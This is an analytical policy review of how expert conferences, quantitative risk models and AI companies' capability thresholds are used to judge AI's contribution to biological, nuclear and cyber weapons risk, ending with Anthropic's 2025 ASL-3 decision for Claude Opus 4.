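It is unclear how many of the AI specialists in the Delphi study also understood weapons. On 8 and 9 April 2026 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research centre in Monterey, California, brought AI and weapons specialists together at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to discuss how AI changes nuclear and biological risks. More than 100 people attended from AI companies, American national laboratories, foreign ministries, universities and think tanks. Ten weeks later the organisers published seven principles but no estimates of risk.

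*AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) explains why the organisers wanted both groups. AI companies may be the first to notice a new capability, but weapons experts are needed to judge whether it is dangerous. The surveys support this, since most of the biologists questioned in 2025 expected AI to pass the virology test about five years later than it did. Treaty negotiations were no better as a forum for discussion. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) reports that negotiators at the 2026 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty removed every reference to AI from the draft text, and that the review ended without an agreed document.

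### Two days at Asilomar

The organisers put experts from different fields on the same panels. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CNS Conference Agenda* (2026) lists a panel on stopping people from using AI to acquire weapons, which included a former Pentagon official now at OpenAI and an associate director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. A Google DeepMind employee and a Swiss diplomat continued the discussion later that day. Smaller groups then discussed biological threats, governance and the use of AI to forecast nuclear proliferation. The second day covered escalation in a crisis and views from South Asia, China, Europe and Russia.

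The opening panel considered how AI had changed the technical barriers to nuclear and biological weapons for states and other groups. None of its listed questions was about the likelihood of an attack, and nobody on the panel was from an AI company. Only two of the roughly 40 speakers and moderators on the programme listed an AI developer as their employer. The speakers and moderators were mainly weapons and security specialists, though others from the AI industry attended and may have spoken from the floor.

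### Who adopted the principles

At two earlier Asilomar meetings, organizers checked whether participants supported the conclusions. In 1975, biologists voted on draft rules for recombinant DNA research before leaving. In 2017, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, kept only the AI principles that at least 90 percent of participants supported.

The 2026 programme gave principles much less time. On the first afternoon, three small groups were to discuss them "if time permits" in a 75-minute session that also had to cover each group's main subject. If 100 people had divided evenly among the groups, each person would have had just over two minutes to speak. Principles were also one of four topics in the two-hour closing session. The programme lists no vote. The following week, the organisers announced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies'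 *CNS Organizes Iconic Asilomar Conference on AI and WMD* (2026) that the conference secretariat would soon produce a statement.

The statement came out on 18 June, after what Shaw and colleagues call "further deliberation". In *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026), the secretariat adopts the principles "on the basis of deliberations" among the experts. Its five authors were the moderator and four of the five speakers of the closing session. The organisers mention no vote, round of comments or dissent. Some participants may have commented privately during the ten weeks, but readers cannot tell how many of the 100 would support any given principle. It is therefore safer to attribute the principles to five specialists in non-proliferation who had listened to two days of discussion. Shaw and colleagues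 add that several leading AI companies and a number of states, which they do not name, have endorsed the need for further meetings, but this does not amount to endorsing the principles.

### What the principles ask of AI developers

Four of the seven principles bear most directly on AI developers and the use of weapons.

| Principle | What it asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI must protect human survival | AI systems strengthen the barriers to using nuclear and biological weapons and never weaken them | Whether a model that helps both vaccine researchers and attackers breaks the rule |
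| Humans control the use of nuclear weapons | AI never starts, authorises or causes nuclear use, and new warning and command systems enter service only if shown to reduce the risk of it | How anyone would show this |
| Developers help to govern risks in advance | They assess new capabilities before release and support stronger oversight as risks increase | How much risk calls for how much oversight |
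| AI must not enable disinformation or attacks on facilities | Safeguards against realistic falsehoods about weapons, and protection of nuclear and biological sites | How strong the safeguards must be |

The other three cover arms control, the use of AI to monitor treaty compliance, and international cooperation. They include the sensible point that limits on access to dangerous capabilities should be combined with efforts to reduce the reasons for wanting them.

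None of the seven gives a probability or a numerical threshold, and Shaw and colleagues write that shared thresholds still have to be developed. Many principles can do without numbers, but the rule on nuclear systems depends on an estimate. In the 2024 Carnegie workshops, participants' estimates for a single crisis with China differed by twenty orders of magnitude. It is hard to imagine evidence that would persuade all of them that a new warning system had made nuclear war less likely. A strict reading of the rule would therefore block nearly every new system, and a loose one would allow any system its designers believed to be safer.

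General wording can also hide disagreement. The first principle is that nuclear and biological weapons pose extinction risks. The biorisk experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament could all sign it, although the two groups' median estimates of the risk from an engineered pathogen differed a hundredfold. They would probably disagree about how much a company should give up to comply with it.

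### Thresholds without probabilities in Paris

A smaller meeting had already discussed thresholds directly. On 11 February 2025, during an international AI summit in Paris, RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that Sam Nunn co-founded, gathered about 25 experts from governments, AI developers and research institutions. According to NTI, one goal was a shared framework for thresholds in AI development that present unacceptable biological risks. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* describes pre-workshop questionnaires and three sessions, which covered risk thresholds and safeguards, research priorities, and cooperation.

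The questionnaires were an improvement on an ordinary conference because they recorded what people thought before anyone could influence them. RAND does not mention a second round of questionnaires after the discussion, like the one in the IDEA protocol, and its summary reports the workshop's themes rather than individual answers, so it does not show whether the discussion changed anyone's mind.

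The participants do not seem to have settled on a threshold, since NTI reports that they stressed how important it was for technical experts to agree on red lines. They did agree on the form that thresholds should take. Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues (2025), in *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures*, report support for "if–then" rules, in which a measurable trigger leads to a response chosen in advance. Such rules allow timely action even when nobody can quantify the whole risk.

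If the group had agreed that developers must add safeguards once a model matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the rule would have taken effect in April 2025, two months after the workshop. People who disagree widely about the chance of an epidemic could all have accepted this rule, but they would still have needed some view of the risk to choose the trigger. The safeguards would also apply too early if the test proved easier for AI than expected. AI companies' own capability thresholds work similarly.

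The workshop also proposed eight actions, including common international standards, safe environments for testing AI models, and "coalitions of the willing" that could act before everyone agreed.

### The Federation of American Scientists' roundtables

Scientists from the Manhattan Project founded the Federation of American Scientists in 1945. In 2025 and 2026 it held six roundtables on AI and global risks, with funding from the Future of Life Institute, and more than 300 people attended its workshops. Its final report, *Converging Risks* (2026), explains that the project sought a more coherent understanding of the risks rather than consensus.

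Thirty people attended the first meeting, in February 2025, on nuclear command and control. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports that the participants knew of no American guidance or metrics for judging proposals to put AI into these systems. Supporters hope that AI would give leaders more time to decide in a crisis. The participants pointed out that governments could gain time in other ways, perhaps at less risk, and that rapid analysis by a machine might push leaders to decide sooner.

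A year later, more than 60 people returned to the subject. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that they divided the use of AI in nuclear systems into eight kinds, including maintenance, weapons research, early warning, war planning and advice to the president. They considered research less risky and thought that decision support could carry extreme risks. They did not agree on whether AI would make the nuclear domain safer or more dangerous. The 2024 nuclear survey had asked about a moratorium on "high-risk uses" of AI, and a later survey could use this list to ask about each use separately.

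More than 50 experts who discussed biology in June 2025 distinguished two ways AI could add to the danger, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026). Chatbots may help people with little training, while specialised design tools may extend what skilled scientists can do. Active Site's trial tested only whether chatbots help beginners. The experts disagreed about how much AI would help anyone in practice, partly because laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to learn from text. One expert noted that the research shaping policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and used models created in 2022.

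*Converging Risks* brings the discussions together in a formula:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

It resembles the calculation in the reactor studies, but the Federation puts no numbers into it and values it for showing where governments could intervene. The report also sorts opinion about AI into three camps, which see it as overhyped, as a powerful but normal technology, or as a step towards autonomous systems that people may fail to control, and predicts no agreement among them in the near term. It does not give the number of participants in each camp, although they could easily have been asked.

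### What discussion adds

Meetings are a good way to find dangers that a questionnaire would miss, because survey organisers can ask only about events they have thought of. The 2024 nuclear survey began with 14 interviews for much the same reason. After Asilomar, Shaw and colleagues concluded that most of the nuclear and biological risks from AI may lie between human extinction and the "bomb in a cave", a weapon that terrorists build with AI's help. For example, AI might help a technically advanced country overcome an obstacle to building a bomb, or persuade leaders in a crisis that they have a brief advantage. But discussing such a possibility does not show how likely it is, and people may come to think a scenario is more probable simply because they have discussed it at length.

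Discussion can also expose differences in language. At the 2026 nuclear roundtable, participants observed that policymakers often know too little about AI models to write precise rules, while AI developers know too little about nuclear operations to foresee how their systems would behave in them. Several called this a translation problem. Agreeing on a phrase does not always solve the problem. Participants at the Federation's first workshop had noted that four of the five major nuclear powers had promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, without any agreed understanding of what that meant in practice. Almost sixteen months later, the Asilomar principles called for "meaningful human control". They are more specific than the earlier promises because they require that people can review and override an AI system's output, but they do not specify how much time or information a leader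 would need to do so.

Experts at a closed meeting can also discuss information that should not be published. A few specialists meeting privately could have shared the reasoning about pathogens that the 2022 tournament left out as too hazardous. Participants in the biology roundtable suggested publishing general findings and passing sensitive details to selected people through protected channels. This advantage applies mainly to small meetings. The Federation's first workshop was unclassified, and the Asilomar conference was poorly suited to discussing secrets because it had 100 participants and a forum for students. Outsiders also cannot check conclusions based on evidence they are not allowed to see.

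### Invited guests and missing votes

Organisers usually invite people they know, as Lugar did. Shaw and colleagues admit that the Asilomar process must now reach beyond participants "already convinced that AI will shape global security". They also admit that a process dominated by powerful Western states and their richest companies would lack legitimacy.

The meetings also shared participants with the Federation's project. At least five people on the Asilomar programme contributed to the project, including James Acton, a co-author of the Carnegie study of nuclear escalation, and Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute. Jaime Yassif, who co-chaired the Paris workshop, contributed too. All three efforts called for AI developers to work more closely with governments and security experts. That may well be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected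 groups would have been.

People who speak under their own names, in front of colleagues and possible employers, have reasons to avoid being the only one to object. Nothing published shows that anyone at Asilomar held back an objection, but a principle such as "AI must protect human survival" is awkward to oppose in public. Other organisers avoided the problem by not claiming agreement. Pugwash, an organisation of scientists that works for nuclear disarmament, gathered 20 specialists on AI and nuclear weapons in Rome in July 2026 and warned readers not to treat the resulting report as a consensus statement. The Federation likewise notes that no participant should be assumed to endorse its policy options. These disclaimers protect participants in the minority but leave readers unsure who holds which views.

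The greatest drawback is the lack of a record of individual judgements. The Federation's accounts of its roundtables use words such as "some", "several" and "many". At a meeting of 60 people, "several" could mean four or fifteen. The 2015 bioweapons Delphi at least reported how many of its experts wanted a red line for research. Without individual answers, nobody can tell whether the biologists disagreed with the AI developers, whether two days of argument changed any minds, or which experts turned out to be right years later.

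Organisers could easily fix this by handing out a short anonymous form before the first session and again after the last. The form could list the seven principles and ask participants which ones they support and how likely they consider the events that the principles are meant to prevent. A second Asilomar conference is due in April 2027, in partnership with the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab.

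## Models that turn expert estimates into risk thresholds

The Asilomar principles call for stronger oversight as the risk from an AI system increases, but give no figure for either. A few researchers have tried to supply one. They break an attack into parts, ask experts to estimate each part, and multiply the estimates to get the expected harm, which a company or regulator can compare with a limit.

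### The calculation and who can judge its parts

For one kind of attack,

expected harm per year = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm done by a success. AI's contribution is the difference between the same calculation with AI (marked 1) and without it (marked 0), added up over every kind of attack:

AI's contribution = Σ (N₁ × P₁ × h₁ − N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

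Suppose that without AI someone attempts an attack once every five years, with a 1 percent chance of starting an epidemic that kills a million people. Expected harm is 0.2 × 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 2,000 deaths a year, although in nearly every year nobody dies. If AI raises the number of attempts to 0.3 a year and the chance of success to 3 percent, expected harm is 9,000 deaths a year, so AI adds 7,000. The extra attempts alone would add 1,000 deaths, and the higher chance of success alone would add 4,000. The other 2,000 arise because the extra attempts also have the higher chance of success. Researchers who studied each effect separately and added the results would miss these deaths.

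No single profession can judge all the terms.

| Term | Who can judge it | What they have to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Terrorism and weapons specialists | Past plots, extremist writings, intelligence that is often secret |
| Chance of success without AI | Biologists for the laboratory work, security specialists for the rest | Teaching and laboratory experience, failed plots |
| Change in that chance with AI | AI evaluators working with biologists | Test scores, trials such as Active Site's |
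| Harm per success | Epidemiologists | Natural epidemics |

AI developers' tests help estimate only one of these rows, the change that AI makes. An error in any row changes the result by the same proportion. If the terrorism specialists estimate ten times too many attempts, expected harm comes out ten times too high, however careful the biologists and AI evaluators were.

### Righetti's model of a lone attacker

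Righetti, a researcher at GovAI, which studies AI policy, applied this calculation to the risk that an individual or a group of up to five releases an engineered virus and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. His estimates are a lower bound on the total biological risk because they leave out states, anthrax and organisations as large as Aum Shinrikyo.

His model has six parameters:

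- how many people have a given level of education and enough money
- what share of them could make a known virus in a laboratory
- what share of those could also overcome the practical obstacles outside one
- what share would try in a given year
- how likely an attack is to start an epidemic
- how many people the epidemic would kill

The evidence for these varies greatly in quality. The number of people comes from statistics on degrees and wealth, and the number of deaths comes from records of natural epidemics. For laboratory skill, Righetti relied on interviews, published estimates and the 2025 survey on language models and epidemics. For the practical obstacles, he used reference classes, which are sets of past events similar enough to suggest a rate. One database lists 581 attempts by terrorists and other non-state groups to obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon,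 of which 263 succeeded. Among individuals seeking biological agents, 10 of 48 succeeded. He also looked at 23 elaborate robberies, of which five failed, and 32 plots to kill American presidents since the Second World War, of which two injured the target.

He then imagined that AI had passed two tests. In the first, a randomised trial, it enabled an extra 10 percent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza within three months. In the second, it helped graduates write attack plans that a panel of security judges rated as satisfactory. Mid-2025 models would probably have failed the first test. Active Site's trial was shorter and used separate tasks, but its results suggest that a gain of more than about 7 percentage points was unlikely.

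The table gives Righetti's central values without and with such AI. The last row is calculated from the rows above it.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Of those, could overcome the practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Of those, would try in a year, per million | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
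| Chance of an attack in a year | 0.6% → 1.2% | 0.16% → 3.4% | 0.05% → 1.0% |

The chances of an attack add up to about 0.8 percent a year without AI and 5.7 percent with it. Righetti gives an attack a 20 percent chance of starting an epidemic, so the annual risk of an epidemic rises from 0.16 to 1.1 percent, close to the 0.15 and 1.05 percent he reports. His summary tables label the third row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but he treats it in his text and results as the share who get through.

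### Checking the headline figures

GovAI has published two sets of results. In the summary on its website, Righetti reports a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percent a year, equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths or $120 billion in damage. The full report gives those two percentages as the medians of his outside reviewers. His own estimate there is a rise from 0.15 to about 1 percent, with 12,000 extra deaths a year and about $100 billion in damage.

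The website's figures are roughly consistent. Multiplying the extra 0.5 percentage points by the 2.5 million deaths Righetti expects from an epidemic gives 12,500 deaths a year. The $120 billion implies $12 million per death. The full report uses $8.75 million per death, a figure from the US government's disaster agency, which values 12,000 deaths at $105 billion.

The full report's death toll looks too low by the same test. Multiplying the extra 0.9 percentage points by 2.5 million gives 22,500, nearly twice the 12,000 he reports. This is probably because 2.5 million is a mean, while his headline death tolls are medians from a simulation that tried many combinations of values. A few very deadly outcomes pull a mean far above a median. His median for deaths with AI is 14,000 a year, with a 90 percent range of 1,200 to 305,000. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale,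 a common assumption, the mean is about four times the median, or nearly 60,000. Expected harm is a mean, so a regulator that sets a limit on expected harm should compare that limit with the mean death toll.

The increase also depends heavily on Righetti's assumption that people without a biology PhD would be twice as willing to try if AI made success more likely. Without that assumption, the risk with AI would be about 0.7 percent instead of 1.1 percent, so it accounts for nearly half of the increase. The assumption is a reasonable guess, but no laboratory trial or test of an AI model could confirm it.

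The model's weakest evidence is on how many people would try. Righetti counted about two cases in 30 years in which science graduates might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could have made one. The surveyed forecasters gave far higher rates, from about 1 to 100 attempts a year per million PhDs. Righetti thought some of them had misread the question, and he settled on 0.3. He may well be right, but using even the low end of their range for PhDs would nearly triple his estimate of the risk without AI.

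### What the reviewers thought

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Righetti chose specialists whose published views differed, and the superforecasters were among the strongest participants in the 2025 survey. Each reviewer gave a low and a high value for every parameter, saw what the model implied, and could then give a different overall estimate. Afterwards they read a summary of one another's answers and could revise their own.

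The reviewers' median estimate of the annual risk without AI was 0.1 percent, compared with Righetti's 0.15 percent. With AI, their median was 0.6 percent, compared with his estimate of about 1 percent. Expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 in their estimates and from 2,000 to 14,000 in his. The estimates are close for such a subject, but the reviewers had read a draft containing his estimates and reasons, which probably drew their answers towards his. Some reviewers' ranges did not overlap on several parameters, so the similar medians may conceal real disagreement.

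Uncertainty grew with each multiplication. The reviewers' typical range spanned a factor of about ten for the number of capable people, about a hundred for the risk of an epidemic and about a thousand for expected deaths. The model is therefore more useful for finding which assumptions matter than for producing a precise estimate. It also does not independently confirm the 2025 survey's estimate of 0.3 percent a year for all large human-caused epidemics, because Righetti used answers from that survey and helped to write it.

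### Attackers who adapt

Multiplying fixed probabilities works well for reactors, because parts such as valves fail by chance. In *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), a committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, objected to applying the same approach to terrorists. The committee had reviewed the department's 2006 assessment of bioterrorism, which followed attacks through a long chain of events with a probability at each stage. It reported mathematical mistakes and models far more detailed than the data could support. Its more basic complaint was that the department had treated terrorists' decisions as chance events, when terrorists observe a country's defences and choose what serves their aims.

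An invented example shows how much this can matter. Attackers use one method in 80 percent of attempts, with a 10 percent chance of success, and another in the remaining 20 percent, with a 5 percent chance. The average chance of success is 9 percent. A new defence then cuts the first method's chance of success to 1 percent. If attackers keep choosing methods as before, the average falls to 1.8 percent, and the defence appears to have removed 80 percent of the risk. If they all switch to the second method, the average is 5 percent, and the true reduction is 44 percent.

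The committee wanted the department to model attackers as opponents with their own goals. In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), Barry Ezell and colleagues, including a department official and the elicitation specialist Detlof von Winterfeldt, defended the use of probabilities. They argued that no single method was enough for terrorism, and that chains of probabilities could be combined with models of the attacker's choices. Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox disagreed in a 2011 article, pointing out that experts' probabilities can mislead because an attacker's choice depends on what the attacker knows, which may differ from what the defender's experts know.

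Ezell's position is more practical, because a defender who doesn't know what an attacker will choose has to represent that uncertainty somehow, and a probability is a reasonable way to do it. But the estimate has to change whenever the defences or the tools change, which is easy to forget once it is a number in a table. Righetti makes a rough adjustment of this kind when he doubles willingness. His model does not cover an attacker who finds one AI system well guarded and turns to another, so it would make one company's safeguards look more effective than they are.

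### The SaferAI method

SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on managing AI risks, has turned the calculation into a general procedure. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

1. Choose a few representative attacks, each with an attacker, a target and a method.
2. Break each attack into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the stages that must succeed and the damage.
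3. Estimate all of these without AI.
4. Choose measures of AI ability, usually scores on standard tests, that bear on each quantity.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change as the scores rise.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation into a range for the total harm.

The procedure was developed on cyberattacks, where the categories of attacker, target and method produced 560 possible combinations. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reduces these to nine.

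The main innovation is linking test scores to risk. Experts see a task from a test and imagine that it is the hardest one a model can reliably solve. Following the IDEA protocol, they then estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with that model would be to develop a certain piece of malware. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. When a new model comes out, the researchers can use its score to find the corresponding risk estimate without reconvening the panel.

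The simulation also avoids an error that affected attempts to combine the Lugar Survey's results. It takes all the numbers in each run from a single expert, so it never multiplies one person's high estimate for the number of attackers by another's low estimate for their success. The total therefore reflects what each expert's beliefs imply together.

Murray and colleagues tested whether their review of the no-AI estimates would catch mistakes. They secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity specialist, along with their rationales, and he objected to all three. This check takes little effort and other elicitations could copy it, but it involved only one reviewer, in a field with plenty of data from past attacks.

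Two simplifications probably make the totals too low. First, the model does not automatically raise the number of attackers when success becomes more likely. This effect accounted for nearly half of the increase in Righetti's model. Second, the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average attack, so they leave out rare attacks that do enormous damage. Such attacks make up most of the risk from weapons of mass destruction, and Murray and colleagues recommend modelling them separately.

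A single scenario can also take experts up to a month of part-time work, and few people know both AI and the relevant field. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated AI's effect on one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Language models produced the estimates for the other eight, and one expert checked them for implausible values.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 specialists, and several of its authors work at SaferAI. It reports no consensus on the best current practice, although the European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires "state of the art" methods. It compares SaferAI's approach with a rival that sets thresholds using a network of linked probabilities, and recommends neither. It also points out that reactor engineers can list in advance most of the ways a plant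 may fail, which nobody can do for a general-purpose AI system.

### Thresholds that inform other thresholds

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argue in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024) that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to determine by themselves whether a company may release a model. Capability thresholds are much easier to check than risk thresholds, they argue, but they don't directly concern harm, which is what people care about, and there is no reason in the capability itself to set the threshold at one level rather than another. They recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use risk models to work out which capabilities would raise the risk above that level, and rely mainly on the resulting capability thresholds when deciding about a release. Risk estimates could play a more direct part as they improve.

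Using a risk estimate to set a trigger differs from using it to decide a release mostly in timing. A company can set a trigger months in advance, publish its reasoning and add a margin for error, whereas a company that estimates the risk just before a launch has a strong interest in a low answer. But an estimate that is too unreliable to decide a release may also be too unreliable to set a trigger, because errors in the risk model carry over into the trigger. Someone therefore has to revise the trigger when the evidence changes.

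### A number for cyberattacks

Anterola, Ball and colleagues followed this advice in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026). They wanted a common minimum threshold that outsiders could check, because companies word their own thresholds differently and often rely on private tests. They compared the world with and without AI for ten types of cyberattack, starting from an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year. They calculated that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview of April 2026 would add $67.9 billion.

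They then compared the result with $1 billion, the level of damage at which a single incident counts as catastrophic under California's AI law. To keep the harm below that level, safeguards would have to cut it to about 1.5 percent of what open public access would cause. Anterola and colleagues stress that the attack volumes, success rates and effects of safeguards are their own illustrative assumptions. They also leave out AI's help to defenders, but show that $18 billion in extra harm would remain even if defenders completely cancelled out the extra low-skill crime, such as phishing. If the cost of cybercrime without AI were also at the bottom of its plausible range, a fifth of the central figure, the extra harm would still be nearly $4 billion.

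The $1 billion limit is very low for a worldwide annual total. It is 0.2 percent of $500 billion, so any model that increased cybercrime by more than 0.2 percent would exceed it. Anterola and colleagues use the limit only as a reference point, and they acknowledge that the law refers to one incident while their figure adds up a great many small ones. A regulator would need a limit designed for annual totals before drawing any conclusion from the comparison.

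The proposed threshold is based on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, not on the dollar figures. Enhanced safeguards would apply once a model, given a fixed amount of computing, could complete the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. Earlier models had never completed it, but two models released in April 2026 have. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten.

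The statistical rule needs to be fixed because a single lucky run can trigger the threshold, which the rule was meant to prevent. It requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, but with the type of interval used, that happens whenever a model succeeds even once. Requiring the lower end to exceed, say, 2 percent would do what was intended. With ten attempts and a 95 percent interval, a model would then have to succeed at least twice to trigger the threshold.

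### Why there is no number for biology

Anterola and colleagues tried the same approach on biological weapons and concluded that the evidence could not support a numerical minimum. Researchers can use crime records and simulated networks to give some check on every term for cyberattacks. There are effectively no past cases of sophisticated biological attacks, nobody has observed an attempt succeed from start to finish, and the harm is hypothetical, so experts can estimate each term but have no outcomes to correct their estimates against.

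A useful indicator would have to cover a whole attack, leave room for better models to score higher and have support from outside the company that designed it. Anterola and colleagues found no available test that met all three criteria. The Virology Capabilities Test has outside support and room for higher scores, but it covers only part of the work an attack requires. AI companies' trials with experts cover more of that work, but outsiders cannot repeat them.

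One of their arguments about how AI affects the chain is misleading. They divide an attack into six stages and suggest that even very large gains at the stages that depend on information may matter little while the physical stages remain hard. The absolute chance of success may indeed stay low, but it can still rise many times over. Suppose the other five stages together have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and AI raises the chance of successful planning from 10 to 90 percent. An attempt would still almost always fail, but its chance of success and the expected harm would both be nine times as high. Gains in planning would matter little only if planning was already easy without AI. If an attacker could succeed at it 80 percent of the time using the internet alone, for example, AI could raise expected harm by at most a quarter.

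For one possible biological threshold, experts would estimate AI's effect on each stage of an attack, and a simulation would combine their estimates. The threshold would apply if AI might at least double the chance of a successful attack, with the increase concentrated in the physical and practical stages. Nobody has yet published the stage-by-stage estimates this requires. A European consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on the problem, with SaferAI responsible for the risk models.

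Righetti's model produces a number, but it doesn't contradict this conclusion. He wanted to know whether certain test results would be worrying, and a range spanning a factor of a hundred can be enough for that. The same evidence may be useless for setting a common threshold, because two companies, and an auditor who trusts neither, must be able to determine whether a particular model has crossed it.

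### Language models in place of experts

Because experts are scarce and slow, researchers have begun to use language models as substitutes. Murray and colleagues gave a model the profiles of five cybersecurity specialists and averaged its answers. The estimates rose with task difficulty, changed sensibly when the imagined attacker or defender became stronger, and closely followed those of one of two human panels. On a full risk model, the simulated estimates of how much AI would help were considerably lower than the human experts' estimates.

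Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels on the scores of AI agents and also compared them with human panels. Two human panels in an earlier malware study had differed by an average of 16.6 points. The simulated panel based on GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of one of them, so it was at least 11 points from the other. When human experts disagree this much, a simulated panel can easily resemble some of them without being right.

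In the ransomware study, simulated and human experts mostly agreed on probabilities but disagreed on the number of attackers and the number of attempts per attacker. Those quantities make up N, the term for which evidence on weapons of mass destruction is weakest. Lorenz and Fritz also reproduced a study in which specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 with strong warming, the two models' medians were about half the specialists' median, and for 2300 the models' estimates differed from each other by a factor of 2.6.

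Five simulated experts on the same model also provide much less than five independent opinions. Different profiles on the same model gave answers 2.4 points apart on average, and only 0.5 points apart after they had seen the group's views. Answers from different models with the same profile stayed more than 4 points apart. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the specialists' profiles with five identical superforecasters, the results changed by 3 points or less. Organisers who want a range of views should therefore use several models, and should not treat agreement among profiles on one model as a sign of certainty.

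One clear use for simulated panels is testing questions before human experts spend hours on them. In the ransomware study, the models' estimates of the ransom were far too low. The instructions gave both the share of victims who pay and the amount they pay, and the models' written reasoning showed that most of the simulated experts had multiplied the two, though the question was only about the amount. Clearer wording removed most of the gap. A similar trial run might have shown Lugar that "major" and "numerous" meant different things to different people.

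None of these tests involved biological or nuclear weapons. The simulated panels predicted AI test scores well because they received detailed information about similar systems. When the researchers hid the names of the tests and of the AI agents, higher estimates tended to go with lower true scores in two of the three sets of predictions. For weapons of mass destruction, much of the relevant information does not exist, is secret or would be dangerous to put in a briefing. A simulated panel that perfectly imitated specialists would also repeat their errors. The people who forecast Active Site's trial, for example, greatly overestimated how many beginners would succeed with AI.

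Researchers could use that trial for a fairer test. They could take a model whose training data end before Active Site published its results, give it the information that the 77 human forecasters had, and compare its predictions with theirs and with the outcome. Accurate predictions would support using simulated panels to estimate how hard laboratory work is, but not how many people would attempt an attack.

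## How AI developers and governments use experts in threshold decisions

Nobody has found enough evidence for a common numerical threshold for biological weapons, but AI developers must still decide whether each new model needs stronger safeguards. The leading companies have written their own thresholds and ask specialists to help test models against them, but company executives make the final decision.

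### What the thresholds measure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the few hundred leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind. For CB-2, Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs, and a weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19.

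The table compares these thresholds with those in OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, the versions that Anterola and colleagues used in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Google DeepMind classify nuclear risks.

| Company | Lower threshold for biology and chemistry | Higher threshold | Nuclear and radiological weapons |
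|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help towards a known weapon for people with basic training | Replaces world-leading specialists in developing a new weapon | No threshold in this policy |
| OpenAI | "High": meaningful help towards a known threat for novices | "Critical": enables experts to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the whole job without people | A subject for research, with no threshold |
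| Google DeepMind | Help for attackers with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | None | The same threshold as for biology |

Anthropic and OpenAI define their thresholds by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its thresholds by expected harm. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could meet OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks without meeting Google DeepMind's. The same could happen in biology. A model that taught thousands of novices to make a biological weapon would be "High" under OpenAI's threshold, but the expected harm might be small if almost none of them wanted to use one.

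None of the three companies gives a probability, and Google DeepMind does not quantify severe harm. In practice, Google DeepMind also has to judge mainly by capability, because no test of an AI model can measure how many people would attempt an attack.

The baseline a model is compared with matters as much as its capability. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's higher threshold uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed baseline, a company could compare each model with its predecessor and never find a significant change, even if six successive models each raised an attacker's chance of success by 20 percent and together roughly tripled it.

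### The decision on Claude Opus 4

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, the strictest it had used. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, the company had not found that the model crossed the threshold for these safeguards but could not rule it out.

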